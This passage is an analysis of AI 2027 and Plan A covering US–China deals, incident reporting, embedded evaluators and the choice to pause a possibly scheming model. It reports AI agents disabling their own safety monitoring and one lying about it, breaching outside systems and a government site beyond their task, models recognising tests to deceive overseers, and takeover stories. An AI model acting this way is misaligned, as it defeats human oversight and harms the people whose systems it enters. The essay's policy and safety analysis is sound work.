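The AI Futures Project expects any agreement to be fragile. According to Friedman, the project's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A deal signed in 2029 would therefore have only about even odds of lasting until the end of the story. Astral Codex Ten points to the START nuclear treaties, which held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine ended them, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. This fragility is the main reason the plan lets AI improve through the early 2030s instead of freezing it. If a deal is likely to last only a decade or two, the governments need to use that time to solve alignment.

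The kill switches are meant to make a collapse of the deal less dangerous, but Friedman thinks they could help to cause one. A government that fears losing its deliberately vulnerable data centres during a false alarm has a reason to strike first, whereas submarines carrying nuclear missiles make a first strike pointless because they would survive it. Kokotajlo replies that the danger exists anyway. If the deal failed and each side feared that the other was racing, they might fire missiles at each other's data centres, and a switch is less likely than a missile to start a world war. Kokotajlo is probably right about a crisis that is already severe, but Friedman is worried about milder ones, in which nobody would have fired a missile but somebody might use a kill switch.

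Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host the data centres. Another critic quoted by thezvi can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the attraction is that America could easily capture them.

One LessWrong commenter worries that if companies have to publish their research, somebody may find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make monitoring large data centres useless. The commenter would restrict what AI researchers may tell one another, as America did with radar. The team answered that Plan A does try to slow the search for better methods, and that censoring researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant added that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it.

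### If AI progress is slower than assumed

Many critics think that superintelligence isn't coming soon, which would make Plan A burdensome and unnecessary. The journalist Timothy Lee found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. thezvi concedes that adopting Plan A would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

The effect would depend on when AI progress slowed. If it slowed before 2028, there would be fewer shocks and less public alarm, and the governments would probably never sign an agreement. If it slowed after they signed, the ceiling itself would have little effect, because no company could reach it. The countries would still face inspections, chip controls and the loss of trade secrets, which might be hard to reverse.

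Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which kind of world we live in. He suggests that sceptics and worriers agree in advance on some warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics don't expect to see the signs and worriers do. In reply, thezvi asks who would make such an agreement and who would keep it, since people have rushed past many supposed red lines in AI almost without noticing.

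### What changed after AI 2027

China wants a deal in both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, AI 2027 and Plan A. In AI 2027, China is behind and asks for a treaty, and the US government rejects an early one in both endings. This is consistent with Plan A's argument that a losing China would accept a tie. The main difference is that Plan A stipulates an American President who also wants a deal.

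The team does argue for some of the conditions that make the President's choice easier. It shows how AI could become the main issue in an election, and it works out inspections in far more detail than AI 2027 does. It also moves the default date for superintelligence from 2027 to 2030, which gives officials more time. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, considers 2030 the most central guess. Kokotajlo expects faster progress and sees about an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. In that case, the new President would take office after the point when the deal was meant to prevent an uncontrolled acceleration.

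Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in another interview that AI 2027's slowdown ending is a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for, because it relies on developers stopping at the last minute. Under Plan A, governments act earlier, when they have more time but less evidence about what a dangerous AI would do.

Kokotajlo already regrets that in the new scenario the American government does nothing important until China has signed. He told Lawfare that the order should probably be reversed, because Americans want AI regulation for reasons unrelated to China, and a government that already restrains its own companies has a better chance of getting a deal. Rodriguez and Cox add that Chinese companies make much of their progress by building on American work, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Richard Ngo, a researcher who reviewed the plan before publication, objected that by writing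 so much about a race with China, the team reinforces the idea that America can win one. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right, but wanted to start from what people in Washington already believe.

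## What officials would know, and whether they would share the decision

The President in Plan A acts after two years of public shocks. Officials in AI 2027 and Veld's variant have only weeks to respond to evidence about a single AI, which they have because somebody leaked a memo. To get any say over a system like Agent-4, officials have to hear about the danger in time, through a leak, a briefing, a mandatory report or an inspector inside the company. They also have to believe the danger is real, although the evidence will probably be ambiguous, and they need some authority to take part in the decision, from a law, a contract or informal pressure.

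### Stories in which no government decides

In some takeover stories, officials never hear about the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about Sable, an AI that hides its plans from Galvanic, the company that built it. In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), an AI secretly gains control of its developer's computers. A better reporting system would not help much in either story, because the companies don't know they have a problem to report.

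*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a takeover scenario to look for gaps in the US government's defences. This scenario is more useful here because people in it do see the danger. A company's new model speeds up AI research about tenfold. Evaluations show that the model can recognise tests and will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably. The evaluators don't think they could tell if it were already lying. The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because they want the model's help with security and control before somebody less careful builds an equally dangerous one.

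A few employees are worried enough to be useful whistleblowers, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. Some national security officials have heard that AI might start improving itself too fast to control. They don't dismiss the idea, but they consider China and AI-enabled weapons more urgent. The employees who have evidence never talk to the officials who have some power, and the company loses control within a few days to a few months.

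Wasil and colleagues suggest a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, auditors inside the companies, and regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. The interviews may be the best of these ideas, because an employee who would never call a hotline might still answer a direct question. But none of these measures would be enough if the official who received the information still thought China was the more urgent problem.

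In a second story in the same paper, a company does want to pause. It plans to stop development for at least a few months while it works on ways to control its model, and it would ask the government to restrict such models only if that work failed. While the options are still under discussion, a foreign power steals the model, probably with an insider's help. American intelligence had already seen signs that foreign states knew about the model and might try to steal it, so officials could have had a warning of the theft before the company asked them for anything. Kwa's version of Anthropic also tries everything else before it goes to politicians, which is understandable but uses up time the government might need.

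| Story | Do officials hear in time? | Do they believe it? | Do they take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | No, the company doesn't notice | The question never comes up | No |
| Wasil and colleagues, refused pause | No, worried staff don't know whom to call | Probably not enough to act | No |
| AI 2027 | Yes, through a newspaper | The committee splits 6–4 | Yes, with seats on the committee |
| Veld's variant | Yes, through a newspaper | Yes, after a week of tests | Yes, the President gives an order |
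| Ruby's story | Yes, the company announces its pause | Enough to express concern | No government tries |
| Plan A | Yes, the shocks are public | Yes, by assumption | Yes, through an agreement with China |

### What governments heard in 2026, and when

Companies use their most advanced systems internally before they release them, and may never release some of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that policymakers overlook this internal use because they concentrate on AI that reaches the public. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses the ambiguity of the word "deployment" to keep information from Britain. A company might find it harder to exploit that ambiguity in a statute than in a promise. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most could be read to cover more than a public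 or commercial release.

The events of 2026 suggest that companies may also not know what their own models have done. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases. Fortune reported that most dated from May or June, so officials who relied on these reports learned of most cases several months after they happened.

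An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach gave Australia a reason to regulate, but the government had no say over how OpenAI developed the agent. This fits AI 2027, in which allied governments know little about what an American company is doing.

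The American government also learned late about an incident on one of its own websites. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing one visa application in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Anthropic therefore took about four months to notice the May incident and about two more weeks to report it. A legal duty to report could shorten the reporting delay, but only better monitoring would lead to such incidents being noticed sooner.

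In AI 2027, a delay like Australia's would have kept the evidence about Agent-4 from officials until December 2027, when it was almost too late to act.

The White House reacted to the visa forms by announcing, through its Super Intelligence Force, that companies must report incidents immediately. President Trump had set up the task force days earlier ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Its leaders said that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to do so. The task force then put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other issues (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force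 starts work with a 120-day clock*).

A company has obvious reasons to keep quiet, and recent government actions could make it more or less willing to report. The task force has urged federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over what Linford (2026) describes in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* as 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. The lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to word reports as narrowly as possible.

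A larger problem is that the memo in AI 2027 doesn't describe an incident. The safety team has some odd test results and a suspicion about Agent-4, so OpenBrain's leaders could honestly say they had no breach to report. Michael's system might cover such suspicions under "other issues", but a company would have to decide that its researchers' doubts were serious enough to send to the Pentagon. The interviews Wasil and colleagues propose would be more likely to reveal such doubts.

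### Evaluators inside the companies

The most promising new channel for information in 2026 came from the companies. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

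Six extra people would have mattered to a safety team as small as OpenBrain's. They would have seen the same oddities as the team without depending on the company for their jobs, and the public might have learned about those oddities without a whistleblower. But they could not have settled whether Agent-4 was scheming. Even the much larger outside team in the slowdown ending settles that question only after the committee has voted to slow down.

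The comparison with bank examiners also slightly overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can publish a report but cannot order changes. Wasil and colleagues wanted auditors who would work for the government, on the model of the resident inspectors in nuclear plants. The current evaluators' reports probably inform officials earlier than a leak would, but they give officials no new power over development. A company that let evaluators in voluntarily could presumably ask them to leave.

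Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed a more direct route, in which a company would send the relevant agencies a description of a very advanced system's abilities, test results and safeguards before starting to use it internally. They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return. Under such a rule, the US government would have had a description of Agent-4 before anyone at OpenBrain became suspicious of it, but OpenBrain would have written that description while it thought the model was fine.

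### The kind of danger officials believe in

Officials can quickly come to believe in a danger when someone can demonstrate it. At the start of 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring companies to test their models and share the results. By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, his administration had decided that Anthropic's Mythos was good enough at hacking to threaten national security. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to about 120.

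Officials can understand why Mythos was dangerous without any theory of the model's goals, because the danger lay in what people could do with it. To accept the leaked memo in AI 2027, they would have to believe that a model which behaves well is only pretending. The nearest real evidence may be two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Officials could cite that statement as a reason either to worry or not to.

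The official testing scheme also concentrates on hacking. In June an executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review before companies release their most capable models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of what models can do in cyberattacks. Such a test would probably have shown officials that Agent-4 was extremely good at hacking, but not whether it was working against OpenBrain. And because the review happens before release, OpenBrain could have used Agent-4 internally for months without one.

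It's hard to judge the framework more precisely because it is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who has seen it or when companies will use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how the big companies had read it by then, most open-source developers had not, and a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the government to release it. Some secrecy makes sense, since a published test is easier to prepare for, but outside experts who haven't seen a test can't point out that it misses deception.

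Somebody in government also has to interpret ambiguous results. In Veld's variant, the government's AI testing body helps assess Agent-4 within a week. The real body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The law in Veld's story authorises 150 times as much for AI safety research.

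The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a related plan, first reported by The Information, to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

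Critics told ABC News that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the President. Both could happen. In AI 2027, a White House adviser with test results might have stopped the President from taking OpenBrain's word that its AIs were obedient. But if the President had already decided to race, an adviser who reported to the White House would find it harder to publish a warning.

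### A committee in two halves

No joint body like AI 2027's Oversight Committee existed by early December 2026, but the companies and the government each had a rough, partial equivalent.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed. In a case like Agent-4's, the auditor would take the evidence to the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

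The government half is the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the other leaders are Michael, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Its members are at least as senior as OpenBrain's overseers. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the group discussed no new laws or rules, Stan reports, but it started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks that has "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.

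So far the task force has mostly asked for information and repairs. In its statement about the visa forms, it told Anthropic to inform the people affected, help them, cooperate with the police and add safeguards. It didn't tell Anthropic to stop training the model or using it internally. By December the task force was more demanding, and gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That would put outside observers in each company, but under the accord they report to the board.

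The government may have more influence over releases than the formal rules give it. One new bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The White House's objection to wider access to Mythos is further evidence of this influence. A company that wants contracts and goodwill has good reason to listen to the President even when no law requires it. But this influence concerns who gets to use a finished model. The argument in AI 2027 is about a model that nobody outside OpenBrain is using, and there is little sign that any official in 2026 gained a say over that kind of decision.

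### How plausible AI 2027's version now looks

A crisis set off by a leak is still plausible. More than a thousand AI company employees publicly called for tools to slow development, so one of them could plausibly pass a memo to a newspaper. The memo would probably describe a suspicion about the company's best internal model that the company can neither confirm nor rule out, which is the kind of evidence companies are least likely to publish.

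However, the leak might be less shocking than it is in the story. In AI 2027, the memo is the public's first serious evidence that a leading AI may be working against its makers. Readers in late 2026 have already seen OpenAI publish a series of reports on its agents' misdeeds. Some officials will have learned from these reports to take a new warning seriously, but others will have got used to seeing such stories every few weeks without major consequences. An ambiguous memo might well get less attention than 20 visa applications did, because the applications reached a government website and nobody disputed that they were real.

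The speed of the government's reaction in AI 2027 looks realistic, since the White House went from a voluntary accord to a reporting rule that was "not optional" in ten days. If a memo like OpenBrain's appeared, officials could probably arrange a meeting between the Super Intelligence Force and a company's leaders within a week. It's less likely that the executives would give officials votes on whether to keep using their best model, or that this White House would ask for votes after telling companies to police themselves. The meeting seems more likely to end with promises from the company than with a 6–4 vote.

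Suppose, for illustration, that officials have an 80% chance of hearing about a dangerous AI in time, a 50% chance of believing what they hear, and a 20% chance of being able to stop the company if they believe it. They would stop the company 8% of the time. Perfect reporting would raise this to 10%, while doubling their chance of being able to stop the company would raise it to 16%. Most of what governments and companies built in 2026 improves reporting. The steps also affect one another. The White House had no formal power over Mythos but got involved because it was frightened. If officials became equally frightened of a model that a company was using only internally, they might find a way to intervene there too. But they would need to be convinced by evidence about the model's intentions, and in 2026 they were convinced by hacking.

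## Whether a close rival makes officials refuse a pause

Officials who hear about a dangerous AI, believe the warning and have the power to stop it may still decide not to, because they think stopping would let China win. The race outcomes in these scenarios depend on this assumption more than on any other about governments. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to stating this assumption. Axios quotes him saying that America can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

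Taken literally, Bessent's remark would rule out a pause however dangerous the AI was. He made it as a political point, not a decision rule, but it helps to see what someone would have to believe for such a rule to make sense.

### Weighing the lead against the danger

Officials at the branch point are weighing the risk of losing control of a misaligned AI for good if they keep using it against the risk that a rival catches up during a pause. How much they lose by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead they were when it began.

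The numbers that follow are illustrative. They assume that the rival keeps working at its old speed, that a lead loses value steadily as the rival closes it, and that a completed pause removes the danger. A three-month pause then costs half of a six-month lead and all of a two-month lead. A pause is worthwhile if

chance of misalignment > (length of pause ÷ length of lead) ÷ H

where H is how many times worse an AI takeover would be than losing the whole lead. The fraction in brackets can't exceed one, because nobody can lose more than the whole lead. Each cell below gives the chance of misalignment at which pausing becomes the better choice. The first figure is for an official who thinks a takeover would be ten times as bad as losing the lead, and the second is for one who thinks they would be equally bad.

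| | One-month pause | Three-month pause | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month lead | 5% / 50% | 10% / 100% | 10% / 100% |
| Six-month lead | 2% / 17% | 5% / 50% | 10% / 100% |
| Twelve-month lead | 1% / 8% | 3% / 25% | 5% / 50% |

A one-month pause uses up little of a year's lead. Even an official who fears China as much as an AI takeover should agree to it if the chance of misalignment is above 8%. A two-month lead leaves almost no room for a pause. OpenBrain might be able to question copies of Agent-4 within a month, but going back to a safer design takes about three months, which is longer than its whole lead, and it can't know at the start which of these it will need. An official who fears both outcomes equally would have to be certain that Agent-4 was misaligned before agreeing to a three-month pause.

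The official who thinks a takeover would be ten times as bad never needs more than a 10% chance of scheming to justify a pause, however short the lead. If this official thought there was a one in three chance that Agent-4 was scheming, pausing would be right in every row. The length of the lead changes the decision only for people who think the danger is quite unlikely, or who fear losing to China nearly as much as they fear losing control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. That estimate covers every AI system over ten years, so it isn't the chance that one particular model is scheming. But Hubinger and an official who thought the chance was close to zero would probably disagree about a pause whatever the lead was.

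The value of a lead might not fall steadily during a pause. If all that matters is who builds superintelligence first, a country could pause for any period shorter than its lead without losing anything, such as three months of a six-month lead. But officials would have to know how long both the lead and the pause would last. In Veld's variant, American intelligence learns how far China has come only when DeepCent suddenly has a much better model. If officials think the lead is six months but it could be two, they should be more reluctant to pause than the middle row suggests.

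The table also leaves out the chance that the rival's AI is misaligned too. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that DeepCent's AI would take over if it got ahead. The threshold for a pause that loses the whole lead then rises from 10% to 28% for the official who considers a takeover ten times as bad as losing the lead. If both countries' AIs are equally likely to be misaligned, which is plausible when the companies use similar methods, pausing alone is not worth it at any probability below 100%.

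As in the debate over Agent-4, an official who accepts this argument should want a joint pause even more. Fear of a reckless rival can therefore explain why a government won't pause alone, but it doesn't explain why the government shows little interest in a joint pause, unless officials also think the rival would cheat.

### How far ahead America is

Kokotajlo put America's lead at about six months when he spoke to Lawfare in August 2026. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Both could be right, because customers compare the models they can buy, while American companies have better ones they haven't released. In September, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful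 than GPT-6 Astra had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems.

A six-month lead is three times what OpenBrain has when its committee votes. If the six-month estimate is right, real officials would have room for a pause of a few weeks. A three-month pause would be a serious sacrifice, but it would still leave about half the lead.

The lead might also last longer than the arithmetic implies, because Chinese companies don't make all of their progress independently. In early September the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If the American agencies are right, an American pause would leave Chinese companies with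 less to copy. A rival that slowed to half speed would need a year to close a six-month gap, so the bottom row of the table would apply. Officials who complain about copying and also insist that any pause would hand China the lead don't seem to have considered that a pause could slow China too.

None of this is precise. It could easily be off by three months in either direction, and an error that large would matter about as much as anything else in the calculation.

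### What players do in exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop an AI that might be plotting against its developer, so the nearest thing to experimental evidence comes from tabletop exercises. AI 2027 credits about 25 of them as a source of ideas, but doesn't report how often the players acting as governments raced, paused or negotiated. The team has kept running exercises since. The most useful clue to what happens in them is Kokotajlo's comment on Veld's variant that upheaval and grand treaties like the ones in that story often occur. This counts against the idea that players simply race to the end, though it's one organiser's impression of his own group's games.

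Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese sides of a race to build AGI, produced the opposite result, at least in the session a journalist watched. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes that session, held in Paris with 12 players, a mix of former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. When human-level AI came within reach, no player was spending anything on safety research. The moderator warned them that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time, but they kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out the human race.

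If the players believed the moderator that the chance of disaster was close to 100%, they should have stopped. Their behaviour makes more sense if each team expected the other to continue, because stopping alone would then only have changed whose AI caused the disaster. TIME does describe the players as sceptical of each other's intentions. They may also have raced because it was only a game.

One session is weak evidence of how often this happens. Facilitators ran 43 of these games over about four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, and so did doubts about whether they would hold.

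The rules of Intelligence Rising assume that very powerful AI is coming within a few years and is likely to be dangerous. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated in Paris, hopes that players leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things can go wrong, and a session that ends in extinction serves that purpose well. A game meant to teach people about the dangers of racing is a poor way to measure how often governments would race, though its purpose is no reason to think anyone steers the players.

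RAND, the American research organisation, runs exercises that look more like a real meeting in Washington. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President. A simulated National Security Adviser leads them through an AI crisis until they recommend a response. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover the Two Moonshots scenario in a companion report, also called *Infinite Potential*. An earlier count by RAND's Rich Girven listed 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and over 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

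The exercises provide a lot of practice, but their design limits what they can reveal about a pause. The players represent one government, so they can propose a deal with China but can't find out whether China would accept it. The scenarios also begin with an acute crisis, whereas OpenBrain's committee has some odd test results and a worried safety team. A group that acts firmly in the exercises might therefore do nothing about a suspicious probe reading.

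In *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, players took the roles of American departments and agencies. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, then saw signs of foreign interference and learned that China might have discovered AGI. No other exercise comes as close to the branch point of AI 2027, where the committee faces almost the same problem. Running the same crisis with several groups, and telling only half of them about China, would test how much a close rival changes the decision much better than another game where everything happens at once.

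The US government has also simulated the race. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce Departments, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and played out possible American and Chinese moves. The results are classified. Sullivan has said that governments must take the possibility of dramatic misalignment extremely seriously, and that he sees no contradiction between safety and winning, because a victory is pointless if the AI then works against the winner. His successors mostly disagree. At least one senior official has thought hard about the race without concluding that safety must come second, which suggests that the scenarios' assumption depends partly on who holds office.

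### The call to slow down

The best real test so far began on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes pacing AI development rather than a safety pause. Companies wouldn't have to halt training, but they would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. Amodei changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face as what he calls a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies first admit embedded evaluators, then companies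 in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and finally the United States and its allies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without sacrificing America's lead. Since that lead is about six months, the US could take the extra time and stay ahead only if China also slowed down or something else held it back. He wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which might hold China back but makes it less likely to cooperate.

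President Trump responded the next day, while at a golf tournament in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation might be needed, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later, The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he had called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and described himself as the only guardrail AI needed. He had dinner with Amodei later that month. *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Trump still opposed a slowdown afterwards, arguing that strict regulation could let China overtake.

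Trump is giving two reasons for refusing. If he refuses because China is close, he might accept a slowdown if the US had a longer lead or China promised to slow down too. If he refuses because the dangers "won't happen", he is putting the chance of misalignment near zero, and even a ten-year lead wouldn't persuade him. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration considered a runaway cycle of AI self-improvement overblown and unlikely. The September refusal fits the race scenarios, but a government that had no rival and didn't believe in the problem would probably have refused too.

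Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, is a better test case because he seems to believe in the danger at least a little. He wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but said that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat. He treats keeping that lead as a limit on safety measures, as do the members of OpenBrain's committee who vote to continue. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, instead called for decisive action to slow development. Superville and Tang note that neither offered concrete steps.

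The officials' argument also hasn't changed much with the size of the lead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to some of OpenAI's best, which undercut the idea that America was comfortably ahead. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warned the following month that unnecessary regulation would let China win. In September 2026 Trump said America was leading and should keep it that way. If officials were weighing the lead against the danger, they should become more willing to slow down as the lead grows. These officials reached the same answer when they felt China closing in and when they felt ahead. That makes it easier to believe that the President in AI 2027's race ending would turn down a treaty after DeepCent has fallen further behind.

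Sacks's own reply to the companies fits the assumption less well. According to Superville and Tang, he pointed out that their leaders set the pace, and told them that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to create it. If every American lab did this, the country would lose its lead as surely as it would under a government order, so someone who thought only the lead mattered wouldn't suggest it. Sacks was probably calling their bluff, though. A few days later, Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported his suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warnings helped set off the debate. The companies can't easily follow the advice either, since some forms of coordination between them are, according to Amodei, legally difficult without government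 support.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September left the pace of development to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished.

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific about the rules and concedes more to the argument about China. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace development.

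The speed limit is the part that most resembles a pause. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might also be able to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. Parekh (2026) says in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version internally. Such a rule might have helped with Agent-4, because OpenBrain would have had a fixed period to test it without anyone having to win a vote first.

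A 14-day wait is about 8% of a six-month lead, and 60 to 90 days is between a third and a half. The lead would shrink by less than that, because companies could continue other research while they waited. Even if all research stopped, an official who thought a takeover ten times as bad as losing the lead should accept the longer wait at a 3–5% chance of serious misalignment, or at 33–50% if they thought the two equally bad. But these figures cover a single wait. A company that trained several generations of models in a year would have to wait several times, and the lead would soon be gone if China didn't do the same.

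Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. He was objecting to Amodei's motives, not disputing how many months America can spare. An official who took both risks seriously would probably have negotiated instead, perhaps by offering 20 days or asking for an exemption if China got too close. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

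### Beijing's answer

In AI 2027, China asks for a pause when it is losing the race, and in Plan A it accepts a tie. The real Chinese government was much less welcoming in September. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

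But Amodei hadn't offered China equal terms. His essay warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and asked America to keep restricting chip sales to prevent one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety looks like when the other side is also limiting its computing power. China would have rejected this proposal whether it wanted to slow down on equal terms or didn't want to slow down at all, so the rejection hardly shows which is true.

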